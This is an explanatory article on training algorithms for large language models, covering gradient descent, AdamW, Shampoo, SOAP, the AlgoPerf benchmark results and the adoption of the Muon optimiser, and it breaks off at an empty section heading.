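# Whether algorithms for training and running AI models can still improve beyond gradient descent and second-order methods

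## How models are trained and run, and what a floor would mean

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the trained model uses them, unchanged, to produce text. Both take computing time, hardware and electricity, and the amount they need depends substantially on the choice of algorithm.

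For the past decade, developers have trained nearly every large model with some refinement of gradient descent, a nineteenth-century method. The standard refinement is AdamW. Since 2024, developers of language models have increasingly used optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) that treat each weight matrix as a whole. It is hard to discuss whether much better methods are possible, or whether these are already close to a floor, without first establishing what they do and what quantity the floor would limit.

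### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For language models, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one quarter contributes ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of 1 contributes 0. A loss of 3.25 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 26 each time.

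The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small distance against its slope. The update is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights together. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the model would also find them, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for a single step. In backpropagation, the computer runs the network forward and keeps the intermediate results of every layer. It then works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus at each layer to find the slopes for that layer's weights and for the output of the layer below. The backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, however many weights there are.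 It also takes memory, because the intermediate results must stay available until the backward pass reaches them.

The true gradient is an average over all the training data, and nobody computes it for a language model. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a random sample of the data, called a batch. The estimate is noisy but takes less computation.

### Curvature, in an example with two weights

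Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is (100x² + y²)/2. The minimum is at x = y = 0, and the slopes are 100x and y. The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so the surface is a long, narrow valley. A gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, x overshoots by more each time and the method diverges, but with η that small, y barely moves. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that the best fixed step size for any quadratic loss of this kind is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures, which is 2/101 here. Each step then shrinks both errors by about 2 per cent (a factor of 99/101), so shrinking them a hundredfold takes about 230 steps. That number depends only on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is called the condition number.

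Newton's method reaches the minimum in one step. It uses the Hessian, the table that records how the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. In this example, the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update is w ← w − H⁻¹g. Dividing the slope 100x by 100 gives x, and dividing the slope y by 1 gives y, so subtracting the results from the weights lands on the minimum. In general, Newton's method builds a quadratic model of the loss around the current point and jumps to the model's minimum (Davenport, 2020, lecture notes). The model matches the loss exactly in this example, but not for a neural network. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that a network's Hessian can contain negative curvature, in which case a Newton step may not lower the loss.

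The inverse Hessian is one example of a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and rotates the gradient before the step. The simplest preconditioners are diagonal, with one factor per weight. A diagonal preconditioner is enough here only because the valley lines up with the axes. Rotating the valley by 45 degrees changes the loss to (50.5u² + 99uv + 50.5v²)/2. The curvature along both axes is then 50.5, so no pair of separate factors improves on equal ones, and the step count goes back to 230. Only a non-diagonal preconditioner can correct for the 99uv term, which couples u with v.

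The full Hessian is too large to use directly because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which would take two million terabytes to store at two bytes each, and inverting the matrix would take further work. Storage is still a problem when the method treats each layer separately. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) notes that a full Newton-type preconditioner for a single m by n weight matrix is an array of size m × n × m × n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that comes to about 560 terabytes. Practical methods therefore use approximations. Shampoo, for instance, keeps one much smaller matrix for the rows and another for the columns.

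Momentum is a remedy that needs fewer resources. The optimiser keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, z ← βz + g, and steps along z. Slopes along the valley keep the same sign from step to step and add up, while slopes across it alternate in sign and largely cancel. Goh shows that, with the best settings, momentum in effect replaces the condition number with its square root. In the example, the error in the long run shrinks to 9/11 of its previous value at each step, which suggests about 23 steps, plus a few to get started. Momentum requires storing one extra number per weight.

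### AdamW

AdamW combines momentum with a diagonal preconditioner. At each step it computes, for every weight separately:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

The first line is momentum, a running average of the slope. The second is a running average of the squared slope, and its square root measures how large that weight's slopes typically are. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The hats mark corrected versions, which divide m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing m̂ by √v̂ gives each weight its own step of roughly size η, whether its slopes are large or tiny. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) observe in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that with the averages switched off, the update keeps only the sign of the slope.

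The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero and is the W in AdamW. Users of the older Adam had added this pull to the gradient, where the division by √v̂ weakened it for weights with large slopes. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved it outside the division and reported that Adam then generalised substantially better on image classification. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common value for λ, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for language models.

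AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight, m and v, and like every diagonal method it can't correct for the turned valley. It is still the usual baseline. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, attributes this partly to engineering: AdamW behaves predictably, engineers know how to spread it over many chips, and there are years of published recipes for using it.

### What counts as second-order

Authors disagree on which optimisers count as "second-order", and therefore on what lies beyond second-order methods. In a footnote, Abreu and colleagues call diagonal preconditioners first-order and all others second-order. By that definition, Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction in a weight matrix's update about the same strength, is second-order. *AdaMuon* (2025) offers a reason for this classification. It says Muon "inherently captures matrix-level second-order structure" because its update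 can be written as (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, where M is the momentum matrix and MMᵀ records how the rows of M vary together.

Others classify a method by what it estimates. Bernstein and Newhouse show that Adam and Shampoo, again with their averages turned off, are steepest descent under an unusual measure of step length. The designer fixes that measure in advance without consulting a Hessian, so Bernstein and Newhouse call these methods "squarely first-order". Xu likewise writes that Muon "is not a classical second-order method". Despite its name, the Newton–Schulz iteration in Muon only computes a matrix factor. The full title of *A unified convergence theory for adaptive first-order methods in the nonconvex case* (2026) also lists Muon and full-matrix AdaGrad among first-order methods, even though full-matrix AdaGrad uses a full matrix as its preconditioner rather than a diagonal one.

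Much of this depends on whether products of gradients measure curvature. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) shows that, for a language model's loss, the average product of gradients at the model's outputs differs from a standard curvature matrix by at most three times the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The average product is therefore a decent approximation of curvature when the model already predicts well, but the bound doesn't guarantee this early in training. The approximation also requires averaging over many examples, and Muon keeps no such statistics. Che therefore treats curvature as missing from Muon and adds it. In a small language-modelling test on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, this lowered the training loss by only 0.38 per cent across three paired runs.

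What a method estimates seems the better criterion for calling it second-order, since it describes what the optimiser computes. By that criterion, Muon is not second-order and Shampoo is a borderline case. The neutral term "matrix-based optimiser" covers Shampoo, its relative SOAP and Muon.

### Batch size and the critical batch size

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the optimiser can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. Up to a threshold called the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps and leaves the total number of tokens unchanged. Above it, the number of steps falls more slowly, so each step saved requires extra tokens. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes this pattern with a simple model.

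Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. From checkpoints along the original training runs, they started several branches with different batch sizes and trained each for two billion tokens. They took the critical size to be the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller ones. For models of both one and seven billion weights, it began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. They acknowledge that the 0.01 tolerance was arbitrary, so the figure is approximate. They used these measurements to retrain the smaller model with a batch that started small and doubled twice, and it reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43 per cent fewer steps.

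The critical batch size seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the relation between batch size and number of steps hardly changes as models grow but does change with the number of training tokens, D. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, 22.91 × D^0.47, which gives a critical batch size of about 3.4 million tokens for 100 billion training tokens.

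### Running the trained model

A trained model produces text by decoding. It processes the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and each pass can begin only after the previous one has produced its token. During training, the whole text is already available, so the network can predict every position at once.

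Decoding is slow mainly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. For example, a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. A data-centre chip that reads roughly three terabytes per second and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second needs nearly 5 milliseconds per token to read those weights, but only about 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, at two operations per weight. Serving many users together lets them share each reading of the weights, but each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and grows with the length of the text. A developer pays for training once per model but for decoding with every token, so a better optimiser doesn't reduce most of these costs.

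### A floor in which resource?

A floor is the least amount of a given resource that any method needs to reach a given performance. The five resources that matter for training are tokens read, sequential optimiser steps, arithmetic operations, elapsed time and memory. Xu lists almost the same five, with gradient evaluations in place of steps, and defines a speed-up as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target divided by the amount the new method needs. The ratio is meaningful only when the resource is specified. In one of Xu's examples, a matrix method uses 20 per cent fewer tokens but makes each step 5 per cent slower, so elapsed time falls by only 16 per cent if the batch size is unchanged.

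In the two-weight valley, Newton's method reaches the floor in steps because it finishes in one, the fewest possible. With a million weights, it has to store a matrix of 10¹² numbers, while gradient descent stores a million. Abreu and colleagues found the same trade-off in real language models of up to 150 million weights. Their near-exact second-order method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, but each of the 54 steps included a full inner round of optimisation, and they concede "substantial computational overhead". SOAP is therefore far above the floor in steps, wherever that floor is, but the step counts don't show how far it is from the floor in arithmetic.

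Cutting training steps to the minimum can also increase the number of tokens needed. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that do not write strictly from left to right, finds that reaching a target loss at a given model size requires a minimum number of steps and a minimum batch size. Below either limit, the model misses the target even with a tuned learning rate. The run that uses the fewest tokens is a compromise between the two, with more steps and a larger batch than the minimums.

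All these limits were measured, but mathematicians have also proved some. Goh presents a version of the best-known proof, by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. The problem is a long row of weights, each coupled only to its neighbours, all starting at zero, with a pull on the first. After k steps, at most the first k weights can have moved. This holds for any method that adds up past gradients, even with a separate factor for each weight, so momentum's rate of convergence is the floor for such methods on this problem. Newton's method falls outside that class and would solve the same problem in one step, and Goh warns that reformulating a problem can change its condition number. Nesterov's floor applies to one class of algorithms on a worst-case problem with noiseless gradients, and training a language model matches none of those conditions very closely.

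### Scaling laws: constants and exponents

Developers rarely care about one loss at one size. They want to know how the loss falls as they spend more, and for that they fit a scaling law to many training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Both vanish as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become. It cannot be zero, because text is partly unpredictable. E can't be observed directly, so it is estimated in the fit along with A, B, a and b. If the estimate is too high, the remaining room for improvement looks too small and the exponents come out too large. A scaling law also describes only one recipe, with a particular architecture, optimiser and kind of data, so we can't use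 it to predict what another recipe could do.

A better optimiser can lower the constant B in such a law or raise the exponent b. If b is 0.30, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the third term takes about ten times as many tokens. An optimiser that needs half the tokens at every scale, a speed-up of 2, lowers B by 19 per cent and leaves b unchanged. Another optimiser might only match the old one at a billion tokens but raise b to 0.33. It would then need about 530 billion tokens where the old one needs a trillion, a speed-up of 1.9. At a thousand times that scale the speed-up would be 3.5, and it would keep growing for as long as the law held. A method whose advantage shrinks as runs grow has a better constant but a worse exponent, and beyond some size it will need more tokens than the old one.

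The two kinds of gain look the same at any single scale. Even over a tenfold range of data, the better exponent in this example raises the speed-up only from 1 to about 1.23, a difference that a badly tuned baseline could easily produce or hide.

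## Shampoo and SOAP as affordable second-order training

Newton's preconditioner is far too large to store for a language model, so researchers have looked for ways to get some of the benefit of curvature information without storing the full matrix.

Hessian-free optimisation, which James Martens introduced for deep networks in 2010, never forms the curvature matrix. A Newton step requires only the vector H⁻¹g, which an iterative solver can approximate from products of the curvature matrix with a series of vectors. Each product measures how the gradient changes when the weights move slightly in one direction, and takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary gradients. The method uses modest memory and takes fewer steps, but each step may require dozens of these products and therefore much more arithmetic.

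K-FAC, by Martens and Roger Grosse (2015), stores an approximation instead. It treats each layer separately and, as Xu describes it, approximates the layer's block of the Fisher matrix (a measure of curvature based on the model's predicted probabilities) by a Kronecker product. A Kronecker product is a large matrix built from two small ones by multiplying each entry of the first by the whole of the second. In K-FAC, one small matrix records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the slopes at its outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only has to invert the small matrices. The drawbacks are that it assumes inputs and output slopes vary independently and has to collect both from inside every layer.

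Like K-FAC, Shampoo, by Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer (2018), keeps two small matrices per layer, but it builds them from the gradient alone. This makes it easier to apply to different kinds of layer, but the case that it measures curvature is weaker than for K-FAC.

### Shampoo step by step

Shampoo treats the gradient of an m by n weight matrix as a matrix G of the same shape. At each step it updates two running averages:

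L ← βL + (1 − β)GGᵀ

R ← βR + (1 − β)GᵀG

L is m by m and records how the rows of the gradient vary together. R is n by n and does the same for the columns. The weights then change by

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

To compute L^(−1/4), the optimiser finds the eigenvectors of L, the directions that L stretches without turning, and replaces each stretch factor λ with λ^(−1/4). L and R both contain squared gradients. AdamW undoes the squaring with one square root, while Shampoo splits the same correction between the two sides of G, so each side uses a fourth root.

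For example, let G have the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). G is 9 times a pattern whose entries are all 0.5, plus 1 times a pattern with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. With the averages switched off, L and R both have the stretch factors 81 and 1, so their inverse fourth roots have the factors 1/3 and 1. Multiplying G by both roots reduces the first pattern's weight from 9 to 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1 and leaves the second's at 1. Shampoo's update is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which both patterns have equal weight. AdamW without its averages would keep only the signs of G's entries and produce a matrix of ones, which is twice the first pattern and contains none of the second.

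For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, L and R hold about 16.8 million numbers each. At two bytes per number, they take 67 megabytes together, while the full preconditioner would take about 560 terabytes. Together, L and R hold as many numbers as AdamW's two averages for the same matrix.

In practice, Shampoo needs more memory than this. It usually stores momentum and the computed roots as well. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that Shampoo and SOAP also keep their matrices in full precision, which doubles the bytes. Elongated weight matrices need even more memory relative to their size. In the feed-forward layers of NVIDIA's eight-billion-weight test model, they measure 4,096 by 21,504, so R alone would have over five times as many entries as the weight matrix. Engineers can cut such matrices into blocks and treat each one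 separately, but this ignores how the blocks vary together.

The roots also take time to compute. Shi and Iwasaki, who helped write the version of Shampoo that Meta uses, list extra memory, extra computation and the more complex root calculation as drawbacks of the method in *Introduction to Distributed Shampoo* (2025). *DASH*, by Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues, still describes the slowdown as significant and proposes a faster implementation. The usual remedy is to recompute the roots only once every several steps and reuse the old ones in between.

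### SOAP

In *SOAP*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found a way to make those old roots less harmful. They proved that a variant of Shampoo that uses square roots instead of fourth roots is equivalent to running Adafactor in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's preconditioner. Adafactor is a memory-saving approximation of Adam, and the eigenbasis is a set of axes along the eigenvectors of L and R. This suggested running Adam itself along those axes.

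SOAP therefore keeps L and R as Shampoo does and stores their eigenvectors as the columns of Q_L and Q_R. At each step, it rotates the gradient to G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R, computes Adam's update N from G′, and rotates the result back as Q_L N Q_Rᵀ. In the two-pattern example, the rotated gradient has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Adam can give each pattern its own step size. This lets SOAP correct for the rotated valley, which Adam alone cannot do.

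SOAP also refreshes its eigenvectors only occasionally, but between refreshes it continues to update Adam's average of squared slopes along the current axes. The axes become slightly wrong as the eigenvectors age, but the step sizes along them stay up to date, whereas in Shampoo both go out of date together. SOAP adds only one setting to Adam's, the number of steps between refreshes. If the eigenvectors matched the original axes, SOAP would be identical to AdamW. Khona and colleagues suggest that this may help developers carry their settings over.

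*Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes the preconditioners of Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations of a single whitening matrix, which would make the components of the gradient uncorrelated and equal in size. SOAP's closer approximation requires more memory. For a square weight matrix, SOAP stores six arrays (momentum, squared slopes, L, R and two sets of eigenvectors), while AdamW stores two.

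### The AlgoPerf competition

The most careful test of Shampoo against a well-tuned relative of AdamW came from AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, attributed stalled progress to the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams and took about 4,000 training runs to score.

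Every entry had to train the same eight models on the same machine, which had eight NVIDIA V100 chips. The organisers measured how long each entry took to reach a fixed validation target. Entrants could change the optimiser, its schedule, the batch size and the order of the data, but not the model. In the "external tuning" contest, they also supplied either a range of settings or a list of five, which had to be the same for every task. The organisers ran five trials per task and counted the fastest, then repeated this procedure five times and took the median. A second contest, "self-tuning", allowed no parallel trials. To discourage entries that fitted only the eight tasks, the organisers also ran altered versions of six of them, and an entry that failed an altered version lost its score on the original task.

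Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest with a score of 0.78, ahead of Schedule-Free AdamW at 0.71 and the NAdamW baseline at 0.57. A score of 1 would mean being the fastest on every task. NAdamW is a version of AdamW with a slightly different form of momentum. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps AdamW's diagonal preconditioner but averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

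The times below, as percentages of each task's time limit, come from Kasimbeg and colleagues.

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 94 | 65 | 67 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 23 | 15 | 13 |
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | missed | missed | missed |
| Classifying images (vision transformer) | 91 | 43 | 57 |
| Recognising speech (Conformer) | 90 | 78 | 92 |
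| Recognising speech (DeepSpeech) | 65 | 62 | 78 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 42 | 18 | 29 |
| Translating text | 86 | 80 | 33 |

The widely quoted figure of 28 per cent is an average over these eight tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues divided Shampoo's time by the baseline's on each task, then took the geometric mean of the ratios. By this measure, Shampoo took 27.87 per cent less elapsed time, a speed-up of about 1.39 times. Both methods missed the ResNet-50 target, so that task counts as a tie at the time limit. Without it, the speed-up would be about 1.45 times.

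By the same measure, Schedule-Free AdamW cut the time by 26.60 per cent without any row or column statistics. Its near-tie with Shampoo depends heavily on one task, translation, so it doesn't show that Shampoo's matrices contributed almost nothing. Excluding translation, the reduction calculated from the table is about 31 per cent for Shampoo and 20 per cent for Schedule-Free AdamW. Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two tasks and won mainly because it did reasonably well on nearly all eight. The competition is good evidence that a matrix-based optimiser can save elapsed time, even counting the time spent computing matrix roots. It is weaker evidence about large language models, since none of the tasks involved training one.

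MLCommons has since added a small language model, moved to newer chips and published another round. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 entries, all under self-tuning rules that required one group of settings for all nine tasks. None used Shampoo or SOAP, so the round provides no new evidence on the 28 per cent figure. Schedule-Free AdamW came first, an entry effectively equivalent to plain AdamW came second, and Muon, the only matrix-based optimiser, came sixth.

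Muon's sixth place partly reflects the competition's rules. In a separate experiment, the organisers tried 100 groups of settings for each of several optimisers on all nine tasks. When they chose the best settings for each task, Muon reached the targets in about half the standard time limit on average (a mean speed score of 1.97), and NAdamW scored 1.51. When they used one group of settings for all nine tasks, Muon's score fell to 0.93 and NAdamW's to 0.99. These scores rely partly on extrapolation for runs that had not yet reached the target, but they suggest that Muon depends more than NAdamW on tuning for each task. The ranking also depends on the targets, as making every target 12 per cent easier moved Muon from sixth place to first.

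### SOAP's failure at eight billion weights

SOAP became unstable when Khona and colleagues tried it on larger models and batches. They began with the public code, which refreshes the eigenvectors every ten steps or so and leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. On a model with 621 million weights and a batch of 12.5 million tokens, the size of the gradients oscillated early in training and the loss jumped shortly after. The oscillations eventually died down and the model recovered. At eight billion weights, training diverged and left the model well behind one trained with AdamW.

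Khona and colleagues blame outdated statistics. Early in large-batch training, the loss surface around the model changes quickly, so axes computed from old gradients can send the next step in a bad direction. That step changes the gradients again, which makes the axes even more outdated. Larger batches probably make this worse because they are used with larger learning rates, which move the weights further between refreshes. Ten steps also cover 125 million tokens at this batch size, compared with 5 million at a batch of half a million, so a delay that is harmless in a small experiment can ruin a large one.

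The loss spikes disappeared and SOAP matched Muon's loss once SOAP refreshed its eigenvectors at every step and included the current gradient in each refresh. More frequent refreshes alone did not help enough. For each refresh, the program multiplies L by the previous eigenvectors and then makes the resulting columns perpendicular again (a QR decomposition), which takes less computation than finding the eigenvectors from scratch. Still, refreshing ten times as often as before gives up part of the saving from infrequent refreshes. Large batches offset some of the added computation because there are fewer steps.

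A further change came from KL-Shampoo, which Wu Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It starts from the fact that L and R together stand in for a much larger matrix, the covariance of all the gradient's entries. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL-Shampoo chooses the L and R whose implied distribution of gradients is closest, by this measure, to the real one. This leads to a different average for the rows:

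L ← βL + (1 − β)GR⁻¹Gᵀ/n

The rule for R is the same, except with L⁻¹ in the middle and m in place of n. In ordinary Shampoo, a strong pattern in the gradient increases both L and R by its full squared size. Here, the update to each matrix first divides out what the other has already captured. Khona and colleagues show that this reduces the condition number of L and R to its square root, from 81 to 9 in the two-pattern example. They suspect that this makes the eigenvectors less vulnerable to rounding errors. The change reduced the remaining spikes and lowered the final loss on a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The combined method, KL-SOAP, did slightly better than Muon in their comparison.

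### Failed trials as evidence of a floor

A developer who tested SOAP at eight billion weights with the public code would have wrongly concluded that the method was worse than AdamW at scale, when the problem was in the code. That conclusion would have fit a familiar pattern, in which an optimiser wins in small experiments but loses its advantage as models grow.

AlgoPerf provides milder examples. In the 2026 round, one version of Muon scored 0.28 and another 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues traced about four-fifths of the difference to better settings, and the rest to the software framework and to dividing the matrix computations among the chips. The winning version of Schedule-Free AdamW missed the language-modelling target, while a version in another framework reached it in 32 per cent of the time limit. As acknowledged in the analysis of the first competition, experiments can only measure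 particular implementations, "not the abstract algorithmic ideas they express".

One success is enough to show that a minimum is lower than people thought, but a failure is evidence only against the version tested. Many failures by different teams would be stronger evidence, provided that the teams did not all use the same code.

Supporters of any failed optimiser can blame its implementation, so the same reasoning can easily become an excuse. The case for SOAP is stronger because Khona and colleagues identified a specific fault, changed the part responsible and compared runs with and without the change at the size where training had collapsed. An optimiser that has failed at scale without such a diagnosis may have a similar fault, or it may be a worse optimiser.

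## Muon and its adoption in large language models

Muon gives nearly the same update as the simplest form of Shampoo, but it doesn't store Shampoo's two matrices or compute any matrix roots. It stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two. Its low memory and compute requirements probably help explain why developers of very large language models adopted it rather than another matrix-based optimiser. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) list three frontier-scale models trained with Muon and say they know of none trained with Shampoo.

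### Muon step by step

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix M into separate patterns and writes it as USVᵀ. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which are the strengths of the patterns. The columns of V and U hold their directions at the layer's input and output. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, Muon computes

M ← μM + G

O ← UVᵀ, where M = USVᵀ

W ← W − ηO

The first line computes the momentum, M. The second keeps every pattern in M but sets its strength to 1, which is called orthonormalisation. Suppose the patterns in M have strengths (singular values) of 10, 1 and 0.1. A plain momentum step would move the weights 100 times as far along the strongest pattern as along the weakest, while Muon would move them equally far along all three. With its averages off, Shampoo did the same to the patterns of strength 9 and 1 in the earlier example. With the averages on,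 the two methods differ because Shampoo rescales the patterns using many past gradients, while Muon uses only the current momentum.

Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long. Muon approximates UVᵀ by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, the operation that AI chips do fastest. The simplest version divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

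X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Since XXᵀX equals US³Vᵀ, each round leaves U and V unchanged and turns every singular value x into 1.5x − 0.5x³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975.

Weak patterns take longer, because the cubic multiplies a tiny value by only about 1.5 per round. In the example, the initial division turns 10, 1 and 0.1 into 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.00995, and the last of these needs 13 rounds to pass 0.975. Practical versions use tuned polynomials with a fifth-power term. A common one, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, more than triples tiny values each round and happens to bring all three of the example's values to about 0.70 in five rounds. Making the values equal matters more than bringing them up to 1, because the learning rate sets the overall size of the step. However, this polynomial does not converge, and it leaves singular values scattered between roughly 0.7 and 1.2.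 In its report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) says it runs eight such rounds and then two with 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which bring the values to almost exactly 1.

None of these polynomials can raise a singular value of zero, so very weak patterns stay weak. Magakyan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models of 77 to 354 million weights with an exact version of Muon that kept only the strongest patterns. Keeping 90 per cent of the patterns worked as well as keeping all of them, and keeping half was only slightly worse. Keeping a quarter made training 10 to 20 per cent less token-efficient, and keeping a tenth made it about 50 per cent less. An approximation therefore seems good enough if it raises the stronger half of the patterns. This becomes harder in some layers as models grow. In a model ten times larger, typical singular values (after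 the initial division) are about 1.8 times smaller in most layers, but up to nine times smaller in some late layers. Five rounds may be too few for those late layers in the largest models.

Muon's extra arithmetic is modest. For a square matrix of width n and a batch of B tokens, each fifth-power round increases the arithmetic needed to train that matrix by a fraction n/B. Five rounds on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix add about 2 per cent at a batch of one million tokens and 0.2 per cent at ten million. When a matrix is spread over many chips, the chips also have to exchange its parts, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

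### The weights that stay on AdamW

Muon suits weights that transform one vector into another. Biases and normalisation weights are lists rather than matrices, so they have no set of patterns to balance. Embedding tables, which give each token its initial vector, and the prediction head, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, are matrices. But each row belongs to a single token, so mixing rows into common patterns is harder to justify. In DeepSeek-V4, AdamW still updates all of these weights, and Muon updates nearly all the others.

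Using two optimisers would normally mean tuning two learning rates. For a matrix whose longer side is n, a typical entry of UVᵀ has size 1/√n, or 1/64 when n = 4,096. AdamW's updates are about the same size in every matrix. DeepSeek multiplies UVᵀ by √n and by a constant that matches the size of AdamW's typical update, so it can reuse AdamW's learning rate. It took this rescaling and the addition of weight decay from a study by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

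### From a small experiment to trillion-weight models

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in a 2024 blog post, *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*, and it became known through a contest to train a small language model quickly. In 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* claimed that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the computation. Independent measurements have generally found smaller gains.

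Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 with Muon and an addition called QK-Clip. A model's attention layers score how relevant each earlier token is by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector. These scores can grow large enough to destabilise training, so QK-Clip scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys when the scores exceed a limit. DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip for DeepSeek-V4 because the model normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, which keeps the scores in range.

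The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Muon remained usable at this size, which is informative because SOAP's public code failed at eight billion weights. The run is much weaker evidence that Muon saves compute. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster convergence and better stability, but its account of the optimiser gives no figure for either, and repeating such a run with AdamW for comparison would be extremely expensive.

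DeepSeek changed the optimiser again for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which appeared in September 2026. Attention layers contain many heads, which compare tokens in different ways. Ordinary Muon treats the query weights of all the heads as one matrix, so heads with strong gradients can take up most of the update. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes "head-wise Muon", which splits the query and key weights by head and orthonormalises each part separately. DeepSeek observed better results than with ordinary Muon and cites the same finding from the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi-K3.

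The other change reduced the optimizer's memory use. The model has 196 billion weights in tables looked up by short sequences of tokens. Each of AdamW's two averages for those tables would take 784 gigabytes at four bytes per number. DeepSeek instead keeps only momentum and applies Sinkhorn balancing: it divides each row of the momentum by its length, then each column by its length, alternating for 11 rounds in total. This gives all rows about the same typical size, and likewise all columns. A rare token's row therefore gets as large an update as a common token's, unless its momentum is so close to zero that the procedure skips it. DeepSeek uses the same method for the token embeddings and the prediction head, and reports that it works better than Adam. It uses AdamW only for the normalisation weights, biases and scaling factors, which are a tiny share of the model.

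*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds Qwen3.8-Flash to the list of models trained with Muon. All these examples come from developers who publish technical reports. Closed laboratories rarely disclose their optimisers, so Muon's share of frontier training is unknown, and some of them may use something better.

### Steepest descent and the spectral norm

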